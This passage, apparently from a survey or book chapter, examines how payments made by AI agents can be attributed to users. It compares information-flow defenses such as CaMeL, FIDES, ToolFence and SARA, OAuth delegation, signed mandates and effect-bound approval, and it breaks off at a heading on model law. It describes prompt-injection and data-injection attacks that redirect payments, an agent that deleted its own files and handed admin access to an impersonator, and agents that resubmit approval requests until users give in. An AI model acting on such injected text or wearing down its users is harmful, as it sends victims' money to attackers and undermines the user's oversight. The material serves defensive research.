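Information-flow control is a computer security technique from the 1970s. A program labels every value, carries the labels along as it combines values, and checks them before a value reaches anything sensitive. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label. Integrity labels mark a value as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Confidentiality labels mark it as public or secret, or list who may read it. Integrity labels matter more for attribution because they concern who could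 have set the value.

A combined value inherits the least trusted label among its parts. With $\sqcup$ for combination,

$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U, \qquad U \sqcup U = U$$

If the agent writes a payment reference by joining the user's word "plumber" to an invoice number from the email, the whole reference is untrusted.

For a payment it helps to record the source as well. In case B, where the user says only "pay the plumber's invoice", the labels would be:

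| Step | Value | Source | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | "Pay the plumber's invoice" | User | Trusted |
| The agent searches the inbox | Sender's address | Mail service | Trusted |
| | Text of the invoice | Plumber's email | Untrusted |
| The agent extracts the details | Amount and account number | Plumber's email | Untrusted |
| The agent adds a reference | "Plumber, invoice 118" | User and plumber's email | Untrusted |
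| The agent proposes the payment | Choice of the payment tool | User | Trusted |
| | Recipient, amount and reference | As above | Untrusted |

A program outside the model then applies a rule to the proposed payment. No wording in the invoice can persuade this program, since it only compares labels. Someone still has to choose the rule, though, and there are several reasonable candidates. A "trusted only" rule requires the recipient's account to come from the user. A "named source" rule also accepts an account from the document that the user told the agent to pay. A "known payee" rule accepts an account from outside text only if it matches one already on record for the plumber. Applied to the four invoice cases, they give these results:

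| Rule | Case A: user gives the account | Case B: account from the invoice | Case C: planted instruction | Case D: agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted only | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Named source | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Known payee | Allowed | Allowed if the account is on record | Blocked | Blocked |

The "named source" rule fails in case C because the planted line is in the same invoice as the real account number, so both numbers carry the same label. The rule would work if the line were in a different email. The "known payee" rule gets all four cases right for a plumber the user has paid before, but it blocks the first payment to a new one. Labels thus let a system enforce a permission exactly, but they don't determine what "pay the plumber's invoice" permits.

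### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies such labels to agents. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
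email = search_inbox("plumber invoice")
bill = extract(email, "account number and amount")
pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The `extract` step calls a quarantined model, which reads the email but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags each result with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy. The privileged model never receives the invoice's text, so a line planted there cannot add a step such as forwarding the inbox to a stranger.

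The line can still affect the account number that the quarantined model returns. *SPA* (2026), a study of agents that work across several requests, points out that a plan can run exactly as the user intended and still send the transfer to an attacker's bank account. Planning first therefore protects the choice of operation, but protecting the choice of recipient depends on the labels and the policy.

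*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, reports that CaMeL stops nearly all injections on AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". Later tests found similar security but a much larger drop in task performance. The table shows results from two teams that compared CaMeL with their own defenses. AgentDyn is a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds while working.

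| Test | Model | Tasks completed without a defense | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.1% | 0% |
| *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% | 40.9% | 0.11% |
| *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 71.7% | 0.28% |
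| *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 65.0% | 25.3% | 0.12% |
| *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.0% | 49.4% | 0.21% |

Both teams had a reason to want CaMeL's drawbacks to look large, but He and colleagues also put the typical loss of utility at about 20%. They blame "static" and "blind" planning, since an agent often can't know which tool it needs until it has read something. The losses on AgentDyn fit this explanation. Estimates of CaMeL's overhead vary with the measure. He and colleagues found that it used about five times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while Li and colleagues measured 82 seconds per task instead of 6.

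CaMeL also does worse outside AgentDojo. Li and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-max and found that 12.3% of attacks succeeded on MCPTox, which hides the attack in a tool's description. A planner that has read only the request still needs to know what its tools do, and *SPA* warns that a malicious description can mislead it before any tool has run. On AgentLAB, where attackers spread their text over many steps of a long task, 35.2% of attacks succeeded.

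A more technical weakness is the language the plans are written in. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python, such as types determined only when a program runs, make it hard to analyze a plan in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for stating the order in which events must happen, so that a checker can verify a plan before it runs.

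### FIDES: keeping the planner's context trusted

If a planning model reads one untrusted email, its whole context becomes a mixture of trusted and untrusted text. Under the rule for combined values, every call it writes afterwards is untrusted, so a strict policy would block even a payment that the user had fully specified.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), deals with this by selectively hiding information from the planner. While the agent runs, FIDES tracks integrity and confidentiality labels and checks them against fixed policies. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES could do a wide range of tasks securely on AgentDojo with a "modest loss in utility". Microsoft now offers a version in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft says the labels spread automatically from one tool call to the next,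 and the framework checks the policy before a sensitive tool runs.

Costa and colleagues also worked out formally what this kind of tracking can enforce. It covers explicit flows, in which a program copies or combines a value. Implicit flows are harder to track. In the earlier example, the user asks the agent to email Alice or Bob depending on the language of a web page. Both names come from the user, so a tracker of explicit flows labels either recipient as trusted, even though the page determined which one the agent chose. This is a security gap, because an attacker who controls the page can steer the choice. The trusted label is still right on the authorization view, because the user left that choice to the page.

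### ToolFence: a list of permitted calls

CaMeL and FIDES enforce the policy they are given, but whoever writes a general policy can't anticipate what each user will ask for. Three systems from 2026 try to derive permissions from the user's request.

In ToolFence, a language model turns the user's request into a list of capabilities before the agent starts. The word is closer here to Hardy's sense of a token that carries permission than to CaMeL's tags on data. Each capability names a tool, the kind of effect it may have, the permitted source of each sensitive argument and the number of times the agent may use it. If the user has given the plumber's account and the amount, the capability is, in simplified form,

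$$\gamma_{\text{pay}} = (\text{send money};\ \text{recipient} \mapsto \text{attest}(q),\ \text{amount} \mapsto \text{attest}(q);\ \kappa = 1)$$

where $\text{attest}(q)$ means the exact value in the request $q$, and $\kappa$ is the number of permitted uses. An argument can instead be "derived", which means that it must come from a stated field in the output of a stated tool. Arguments that carry no risk are free.

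A monitor that contains no language model then checks every proposed call $c$ against a matching capability $\gamma$:

$$\text{StageOK} \wedge \text{ToolEffectOK}(c, \gamma) \wedge \text{BindOK}(c, \gamma) \wedge (\kappa_\gamma > 0)$$

The task must have reached the right stage, the tool and its effect must match, the arguments must come from permitted sources, and the permission must not be used up. Tool output can supply a value for a derived argument but cannot create a capability. If the agent needs a step missing from the list, such as searching a drive for an attachment, a separate model reviews the proposal and may add a capability for that step.

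This design relies on a language model to interpret the user's request. The model can misunderstand the user, but it reads only the request and a vetted list of tools, so an attacker who controls a web page or an email cannot give it instructions.

In AgentDojo tests with four models, no attack succeeded against ToolFence. With Qwen3-max, the agent completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3% without a defense, and took 1.63 times as long. On Agent Security Bench, with Llama 3.3 70B, 5.1% of attacks succeeded. That share rose to 24.0% when Li and colleagues switched off the check on arguments, so checking only whether an agent may use a tool protects much less than also checking what it may use the tool on. When they stopped the system from adding capabilities during a task, security hardly changed, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

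Li and colleagues also tested how specific a permission has to be. On banking tasks, a permission that named only the tool let through 89% of unauthorized proposals. The rate fell to 85% when the permission also specified the source of the arguments, to 45% when it added the stage of the task, and to 6% when it added the number of uses. The monitor rejected no legitimate proposals at any level. The source check had a small effect partly because the researchers had added many proposals to the test that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier payment.

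The remaining 6% all came from one task, in which the user's own request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Li and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of checking where values come from. But the result is defensible as an answer to whose payment it was, because the attacker had deceived the user and the agent did what the user told it to do.

Long tasks are a more serious problem. On AgentLAB, 20% to 38% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. An attacker can spread text over several records to make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model may then approve an overly broad permission. ToolFence would also have trouble with case C. If the recipient is an argument derived from the invoice, the monitor checks that the account number appears in the invoice, so the planted number would pass.

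### SARA: a proposal is not a permission

SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, records whether a value arrived as plain information or as part of a proposed action. For example, an email address is plain information in a contact list, but part of a proposal in a request to forward a report to it. SARA keeps a record of the proposal and examines later calls more closely, without treating the proposal as an attack.

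It maintains three records as the agent works:

- a contract $K$, which a model draws up from the user's request and which lists the permitted effects, operations and targets
- a set $F_t$ of actions and arguments that outside text has proposed
- a history $H_t$ of calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded.

To fill the second record, a separate model reads each tool output without the user's request and determines whether the text alone would prompt a particular tool call. Once that has happened, any call with an outside effect must pass a joint test:

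$$\text{Auth}(c) = G(c) \wedge C(c) \wedge A(c)$$

$G$ requires the call to stay within the contract. $C$ requires the objects it depends on to come from earlier successful steps of the same task. $A$ requires each argument to have support from either the user or that history. Under a further rule, if a value such as an account number first appeared in an outside proposal, its later appearance in the history doesn't count as support for using it, but the user's request still does.

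With GPT-4o-mini, SARA reduced attack success from 15.8% to 0.06% on AgentDojo and from 16.1% to 0.17% on AgentDyn. Completion of ordinary tasks fell by 6 and 9 percentage points, compared with 32 and 40 for CaMeL in the same tests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, attack success fell from above 30% to about 0.6% on both benchmarks. An agent using SARA read roughly twice as many tokens as an undefended one.

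The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time. Attacks succeeded about 3% of the time without the record of outside proposals, and about 2.6% without the check on arguments. Removing the history of successful steps did not make the system less secure, but task completion under attack fell from 63.4% to 53.5% on AgentDojo and from 54.9% to 42.1% on AgentDyn. This drop supports the main premise of the authorization view, because it shows how often an agent needs details that the user could not have supplied.

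SARA could in principle separate case B from case C, even though both account numbers come from the same invoice, because it would treat the number in the payment details as information and the number in the planted line as part of a proposal. But many real invoices contain a sentence such as "please transfer the amount to the account below", which is also a proposal, so SARA might reject an honest payment unless it read the contract as covering whatever account the invoice gives. Models make these judgments, and the paper accepts that they can be wrong in either direction. SARA also does not claim to stop attacks that only falsify data, such as a forged account number with no instruction attached.

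### PROVISO: learning the decision

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states a rule similar to those above. The user and the deployment must authorize an action's operation and target, but outside text may supply other arguments. In the paper's example, the user names the account for an invoice payment, and the invoice contains a line redirecting the money. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but not the recipient. Read literally, this rule would reject the honest payment in case B, where only the invoice gives the account.

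PROVISO trains a small neural network on examples with known outcomes instead of applying the rule directly. The network chooses between the agent's proposed action and an alternative, which may be a refusal or another way of doing the task. It receives each piece of text with a marker for its role, so it represents a sentence from the user differently from the same sentence from a tool. Comparing two actions takes account of the downside of refusing. If the agent proposes to pay the wrong account, the best response is to pay the right one, and a system that can only block payments would leave the plumber unpaid.

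On AgentDojo, the agent completed 85.4% of tasks under attack, and 0.28% of attacks succeeded. SecAlign, the competing defense with the highest completion rate, completed 83.4% of tasks but let 3.46% of attacks through. This is weak evidence for separating sources because the outside text in this test entered the network inside the two candidate runs, without its own marker. A smaller payment experiment tests this more directly. The payment notes and ledger entries that the agent read disagreed with the authorized invoice in a quarter of cases. When Yan and colleagues stopped the network from returning to the text after its first comparison, utility fell from 88.5% to 78.5%, and it fell most where the sources disagreed.

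PROVISO needs labeled examples from each new setting, and its developers did not test it against attacks designed to defeat it. For the AgentDojo result, it also had to carry out both candidate runs in a copy of the environment before choosing one, which is difficult when a step is a real bank transfer. Its decisions are harder to justify afterwards because it produces a score, whereas ToolFence can show which condition a payment failed.

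### When an agent misreads the labels

These defenses assume that the agent, or something near it, knows where each value came from. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, show that an attacker can interfere with this. They divide tool output into trusted data $D_T$, such as the sender's address that a mail service fills in, and untrusted data $D_U$, such as the body of the email. With $I$ for the instructions and $D_A$ for the attacker's text, an ordinary injection works when

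$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

which means that the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. In agent data injection, it behaves as if the text were part of the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$$

The attacker imitates the formatting that separates one field or record from the next. Ordinary software would not accept the imitation, but a language model often does. One email from the attacker might then look to the agent like two, with the second appearing to come from the plumber and giving a new account number. The agent pays the invoice as part of the user's task, but it is wrong about who supplied the number.

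In tests of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, these attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time on structured data of the kind that email and calendar tools return, and 33% to 100% of the time on web page elements. On a version of AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections. The model's training had evidently protected it against ordinary injections but had not helped much against false data. Choi and colleagues also demonstrated attacks on several commercial coding and browsing agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports.

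Defenses that look for instructions hardly helped. A filter trained to recognize injections detected none of the 108, and a checker that compares the agent's actions with the user's request still let 45.4% succeed, because the user wanted the invoice paid. CaMeL's two models without a policy let 25.0% succeed, because the quarantined model returned false values.

Supporters of the authorization view can reply that the attack changes how a model reads the data but does not change a label that a program stores outside the model. The results for CaMeL's other settings largely support this. In the normal setting, 23.1% of attacks succeeded, but Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value, and reported it to CaMeL's developers. In the strict setting, which also tracks implicit flows, none of the 108 attacks succeeded, so the true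 success rate is probably below about 3%. But the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defense, a drop that few users would accept.

A less demanding remedy is to add random characters to field names so that an attacker can't imitate them. This reduced the attacks' success rate to at most 3% when a model only had to read structured data. In the full agent test, 28.7% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks. The attacks that succeeded added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a history it had to add up.

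Even a correct label records only where a value came from, so it does not help if the source supplies a false value. If a thief breaks into the plumber's email account and sends an invoice from it, the mail service records the plumber's address as the sender, and the thief's account number reaches the payment tool with an accurate label. The user permitted a payment to the plumber, so on the authorization view the payment to the thief was not authorized. A rule that accepts any account number from the named invoice would still approve it, and a check against the plumber's known account would stop it only if the user had paid him before.

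## The view that credentials and signed delegation decide

On the credential view, a payment is the user's if the agent made it under a valid signed grant of authority that leads back to the user, regardless of why the model chose to make it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key, including a bank, can verify it. The causal and authorization views both depend on evidence that a bank doesn't have. The user's request, the invoice and the model's probabilities are on other people's computers, and a user who regrets a payment has a reason to misreport them.

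The main argument for this view is that the parties to a payment need the same answer before the money moves. Two banks that check the same signature get the same result, whereas two runs of a counterfactual test can disagree. An attacker can't change the result by rewording an injection. The user also keeps some control, because whoever grants authority can limit or withdraw it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want any third party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has granted it the necessary permissions.

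### Access tokens

Most proposals build on OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets a calendar service, for example, read someone's bookings from an airline without having the airline password. With an agent and a bank, it works roughly like this:

1. The agent sends the user to the bank's authorization server, the system that issues permissions.
2. The user logs in there and approves the access that the agent has requested.
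3. The server issues an access token, usually a short piece of signed data that describes the permission.
4. The harness attaches the token to each payment request, and the bank's payment service checks it before paying.

The agent never has the user's password. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the language model have no access to the token, so that an injection can't get the model to reveal it. An injection can still get the model to propose a payment, and the harness will then attach the token as usual.

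A token can let an agent either impersonate the user or act as a delegate. If the agent impersonates the user, a bank, for example, can't tell which of them made a payment. A delegate keeps its own identity, and its token names both the user and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020) defines a standard way to request either kind of token. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth by itself pushes agents toward impersonation, or toward broad, long-lived keys, because its designers assumed that a person would be present to consent and that only one program would receive the permission.

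Suppose that in the invoice example the user's assistant hands the payment over to a second agent that only makes payments. The second agent's token might contain these fields, with invented values:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The bank's authorization server | Issuer of the token |
| `sub` | user-4821 | The user on whose behalf the agent acts |
| `client_id` | payment-agent-12 | The agent that presents the token |
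| `act` | payment-agent-12, with assistant-7 nested inside | The current agent and the one before it |
| `aud` | The bank's payment service | The service that may accept the token |
| `scope` | Create payments | The permitted type of operation |
| `authorization_details` | One payment of up to $300 | Limits on this particular permission |
| `exp` | 6 p.m. today | Time of expiry |

In case A, the limits could also include the plumber's account number, whereas in case B the token has to leave the recipient open.

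### How a chain narrows

Each agent in a chain should have no more authority than the one before it. If $S$ is the set of actions that each party may take, then

$$S_{\text{user}} \supseteq S_{\text{assistant}} \supseteq S_{\text{payment agent}}$$

The user can do anything with the bank account. The assistant might have permission to spend $1,000 this week, and the payment agent might have permission to make one payment of up to $300. An injection that reaches only the payment agent can cost the user at most $300.

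Under token exchange, the assistant presents its own token to the authorization server and asks for one with less authority for the payment agent. The server adds a layer to the `act` field with each exchange. The format does not guarantee that each new token carries less authority than the last, so the server has to enforce this. The server signs the finished token, but the agents don't each sign their own step, so a bank has to trust the server's record of who passed authority to whom. The standard treats the earlier entries in the `act` field as information only, and a bank should not base its decision on them.

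*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard permits a nested history of actors but lacks common rules for preserving, extending and checking one. It proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether a recipient can verify it. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace the authority back to the original person. When a payment has passed through several agents, the credential view therefore still relies on evidence that most systems don't produce.

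### A delegation signed by the user

South and colleagues propose adding a signature by the user to the usual tokens. Their scheme has three:

- an ID token, which identifies the user and is the same as in an ordinary login
- an agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and may describe its capabilities and limitations
- a delegation token, which the user signs and which authorizes this agent to act for this user.

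The delegation token contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes (short fingerprints of their contents), so nobody can attach it to a different agent. It has an expiry date or an address for checking whether the user has revoked it, and can include a summary of the agent's goal and limits. The user first logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there. Any service that trusts the provider can then verify all three tokens.

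The limits matter most if an attacker deceives the agent. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a list of folders the agent may read. They recommend relying mainly on limits on resources because tasks are hard to define exactly. Ordinary software can enforce limits on resources regardless of what the model does. A language model would translate the user's plain-language instructions into formal rules, and the user would review them before they took effect. South and colleagues leave the reliability of this translation to future work. They also warn that users who receive too many requests for approval start approving them without reading them.

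### The state of the standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has received several drafts on agent identity. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, wrote the most comprehensive one. They treat an agent as another piece of software that needs an identifier, short-lived credentials and an access token. In the IETF's notes from a June meeting, *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the editors argue that AI is software and that people tend to invent unnecessary "AI" protocols. By September 2026 the working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still some way from a finished standard.

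Kasselman and colleagues call the user's task a "mission" and expect someone to translate it into a list of required permissions before the agent requests a token. That translation caused most of the problems for the authorization view, but they leave it outside the draft's scope. A bank could follow all of their advice and still not know whether "pay the plumber's invoice" authorizes payment to the account printed on the invoice.

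Other drafts deal with narrower gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a single way for different kinds of token to represent an agent and its user, which existing specifications lack. Carleton (2026), of Anthropic, submitted another draft, *Workload Authorization Grant*, in August. Both drafts, like Prasad and colleagues', are individual proposals, which the IETF accepts without endorsing.

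The OpenID Foundation, another standards body, maintains OpenID Connect, which adds logins to OAuth. Kasselman and colleagues' draft already includes two of the foundation's specifications. CIBA lets an authorization server send an approval request to the user's phone, outside the agent's reach. It doesn't fit agents perfectly, because its designers didn't plan for confirmations in the middle of a task. The Shared Signals Framework lets services notify one another when a user withdraws access or an account appears to be compromised. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes adding delegation chains and proof of an agent's identity to OpenID Connect. It is one person's proposal, although it is titled a standard extension.

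### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies have gone further than the general standards, because they need a record of what a customer agreed to buy. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), that record is a mandate, a signed statement of what the user has authorized. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes two versions. When the user is present, a trusted screen shows the finished cart and the user signs it, typically with a key stored in the device's hardware. When the user will be absent, they sign an "open" mandate in advance, with limits that a later purchase must meet. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent similarly uses a chain of signed constraints to record what a user authorized.

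The two kinds of mandate would provide different evidence in a dispute. With a signed cart, a merchant could show that the user's key had signed for this payee and this amount. A user who denied the purchase would have to explain the signature, perhaps by claiming that someone else had used the phone or that the screen had shown a different cart. With an open mandate, the merchant could show only that the purchase fell within limits the user had signed. If the user had authorized "plumbing repairs up to $300" and an injection sent the agent to a dishonest plumber, the record would still look valid. How much weight either signature should have as proof of consent is a legal question.

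Kodathala and colleagues also tested AP2's reference code and were unable to alter a signed payment. Amounts are a single whole number, so an attacker can't add a negative figure to make the total look small, and the code matches payees by an identifier, so a misleading name doesn't redirect the money. The mandate covers that identifier, but the sample screen displayed the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, so two different payees could look the same to the user. Spending limits also failed when the developer hadn't stored a running total, since two payments that were each under the budget both went through. These faults are in the sample code or its integration and don't affect the signature.

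Kodathala and colleagues also cite two less reassuring studies of the protocols. A formal analysis of AP2 and three other payment protocols found inconsistencies in all four. A security analysis of AP2 argues that a valid mandate doesn't guarantee that the transaction matches what the user wanted.

### An injected agent has the same token

In case C, the agent reads the planted line and proposes a payment to the attacker's account. The harness attaches the token from the table above. The bank confirms that its own server issued the token, that the user delegated to this agent, that the agent may create payments, that the amount is under $300 and that the token hasn't expired, so it sends the money to the attacker. The same checks also succeed in case D, where the agent copied the wrong number. This is the confused deputy problem again, since the compiler's license to write to the billing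 file was valid too.

Shorter expiry times and stronger keys don't help, because nobody has stolen a credential. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging an access token for a transaction token, which is valid for a single transaction and stops working if someone changes the amount. This protects a payment as it passes between a bank's internal systems. But the server creates the transaction token from the payment the agent requested, so a payment to the attacker also gets a valid token.

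Supporters of the credential view can accept this result. The user chose the agent and set its limits, and the bank could not tell case C from case B. These are reasons to make the user answer for the payment, but they don't show that the user permitted it, since the agent can hold a valid token in all four cases.

The view works better when the permission is more specific. The user in case B can't name the account at the start, but could approve it once the agent has read the invoice and proposed an exact payment.

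### Approving the exact payment

Many agents pause for approval before they send money or delete files. Kodathala and colleagues argue that this approval protects the user only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that follows. They take the second condition from European payment rules, which require the code a payer enters to be valid only for the amount and payee on the screen. A "yes" typed in the agent's chat window meets neither condition. Kasselman and colleagues likewise refuse to treat a click in the agent's interface as authorization by itself.

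The system that Kodathala and colleagues built, ASU, puts a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent sends the gateway a proposed tool call.
2. The gateway converts the call into a standard description $\Delta$, with every argument and recipient, and computes its fingerprint $h = H(\Delta)$.
3. If its policy requires approval, the gateway stores the call and shows a card on the user's phone. It generates the card from $\Delta$ and puts any explanation by the agent in a separate box marked as untrusted.
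4. The phone signs a second fingerprint, $c = H(h, id, n, g)$. Here $id$ identifies the request, $n$ is a random number for one-time use, and $g$ covers any permission for similar payments that the user has granted at the same time.
5. The gateway verifies the signature and executes the call that it stored. If the agent has changed an argument in the meantime, nothing happens.

In simulations, Kodathala and colleagues tried four attacks after the user had approved something, such as changing the recipient or using an approval twice. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session, and none succeeded against ASU.

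An attacker can also deceive the user before approval, and the risk depends heavily on whether the agent or ASU writes the text on the card. The researchers replayed 609 pairs of user tasks and injections from AgentDojo, with an agent that described the attacker's action as the one the user had requested. The simulated user compared the screen with the task and made no mistakes. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% when ASU did, all through actions that the policy allowed without approval. When the simulated user believed the agent's explanation, the attack succeeded 54% of the time with ASU, the same as without it. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

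Some developers have a language model, rather than a person, approve an agent's actions, so Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current models in that role. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an attacker. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the description and 98% from the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card and none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals were due to placeholder text in the researchers' messages. Without those refusals, the figure would be about 2%.

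The experiments used only simulated users, whose error rates were assumed. The results show what users could notice on a card, but real people may notice less. An agent can also keep sending requests until the user gives in. Even when the number of requests was limited, this succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated user who sometimes missed details. On harmless AgentDojo tasks, ASU asked for approval about 0.75 times per task, which is bearable but reduces the benefit of having an agent.

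Few developers could provide this kind of evidence today. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten popular toolkits for running agents. They were able to test eight approval mechanisms to see whether the action that ran was the one approved. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed. In LangGraph, for example, someone with access to the paused run could change the action's arguments before it resumed. They also read the toolkits' documentation and code, and found none that produces a signed approval an outsider could verify.

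Kodathala and colleagues used a program for checking security protocols to establish what an ASU signature proves. Anyone with the user's public key can verify that the user's device signed for the exact action. To conclude that the user also saw the action, one has to assume that the page on the phone showed it accurately, because the part of the phone that signs doesn't display what it is signing. One also has to assume that nobody else registered a device in the user's name.

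Effect-bound approval brings the credential and authorization views much closer together for the plumber's invoice. If the card shows the amount and the account number and the user approves it, the user has permitted that specific payment, which the original request could not do. But the user has to know what the account number should be. In case C, someone who compares the card with the printed invoice would notice that the numbers differ. If a forger had replaced the printed number, the two numbers would match. In case D, the account belongs to another supplier, and if the user has paid that supplier before, ASU wouldn't show its warning about a new recipient.

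### Claims of authority between agents

When several agents work together, one may act because another tells it that the user has approved. Such claims are easy to fake. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study that Kodathala and colleagues cite, an outsider changed a Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent accepted the outsider as the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access. Two other agents distrusted an email but tried to verify the owner's identity by asking the Discord account that might have been compromised.

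Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, studied whether signatures solve this problem. In one example, an agent receives a message that a $100 expense claim has approval, and it can pay the claim, ask for confirmation or do nothing. Each task had two versions, one in which the message was true and one in which it was false. The agent saw the same text in both, which let the researchers measure how far it relied on the message.

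In some tests the message came with a signed proof, which the payment tool checked with ordinary code:

$$\text{Verify}(\pi) = \text{Bind}(\pi) \wedge \text{Fresh}(\pi) \wedge (\exists Q : Q \subseteq S(\pi))$$

The proof $\pi$ must cover this claim and this action, it must be recent, and its signers $S(\pi)$ must include a group $Q$ that has the right to approve. The size of the smallest such group is called the "authority cut". It is one if any single manager can approve an expense and two if the rule requires two managers out of three. An attacker who controls fewer signers than this can't produce a valid proof of a false claim, as long as the other signers are honest and nobody shares keys.

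Some of the models were unreliable judges of invalid proofs. On 240 false claims with invalid proofs, Nemotron 3 Super requested the payment 52.1% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and 0% for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool rejects every invalid proof by design, so it carried out none of these requests, but with Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick it had to block payment on more than half of the false claims.

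Valid credentials made the models more likely to act on claims without making them more accurate. In a test with 24 tasks, adding an authenticated delegation raised the rate of acting on false claims by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude and 33 to 38 for Nemotron. The rates for true claims rose by similar amounts, because the models had no means of telling true claims from false ones.

A statement that the sender's identity had been verified, without any delegated authority, had less predictable effects. With or without it, Claude never acted and Llama acted on 98.3% of false claims. The statement lowered Nemotron's rate from 50% to 0%, but irrelevant metadata in the same format raised it to 83.3%, so Nemotron may have been reacting to details of the wording. A developer therefore can't rely on a model to weigh a claim of authority that reaches it as text.

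Zhu and colleagues then gave an attacker control of some of the signers. When the attacker controlled fewer signers than the authority cut, Llama made no false payments over 80 tasks. Once it controlled enough, every false payment went through, and the tool accepted each proof as valid. Llama was the only model to pass the preliminary checks for this test, which screened for the expected behavior, so the result is weak evidence of how other models would act. It does confirm that the tool can't detect a false statement if the required signers have signed it.

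Requiring more signatures makes such a lie harder to produce, but it can also stop legitimate work. Under the two-out-of-three rule, Claude carried out only 0.8% of the actions that were actually approved. The protection also depends on the signers being independent. For example, the payment agent might need signatures from both the user's assistant and a second agent before it can pay the plumber. If both signers read the same invoice and follow the planted line, the attacker gets two valid signatures from one piece of text.

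## The view that the law should assign the action to whoever uses the agent

In case C, the money goes to a stranger even though the token is valid, and someone has to bear the loss. On the legal view, whoever was using the agent is responsible for its actions, unless one of a few defined exceptions applies.

The view is easiest to defend for purchases. The user picked the agent, decided how much it could spend and benefits when it finds a low price. The seller had no part in this and can't see what the user asked for or what the agent read. Rerunning the agent or searching the user's inbox for planted instructions could easily cost more than the goods. If an order counted only once someone had ruled out a prompt injection, many sellers would refuse orders from agents or charge more for them. A dishonest buyer could also exploit the delay by keeping concert tickets if their price rose and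 blaming an injection if it fell.

The rule also gives users a reason to set spending limits and choose agents that resist prompt injections. This argument is weaker for consumers, who can't inspect a model and have no say in how its developer trains it. Supporters can reply that the rule applies only between buyer and seller, and that the buyer may still have a claim against the company that provides the agent.

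### Article 7 of the UNCITRAL model law

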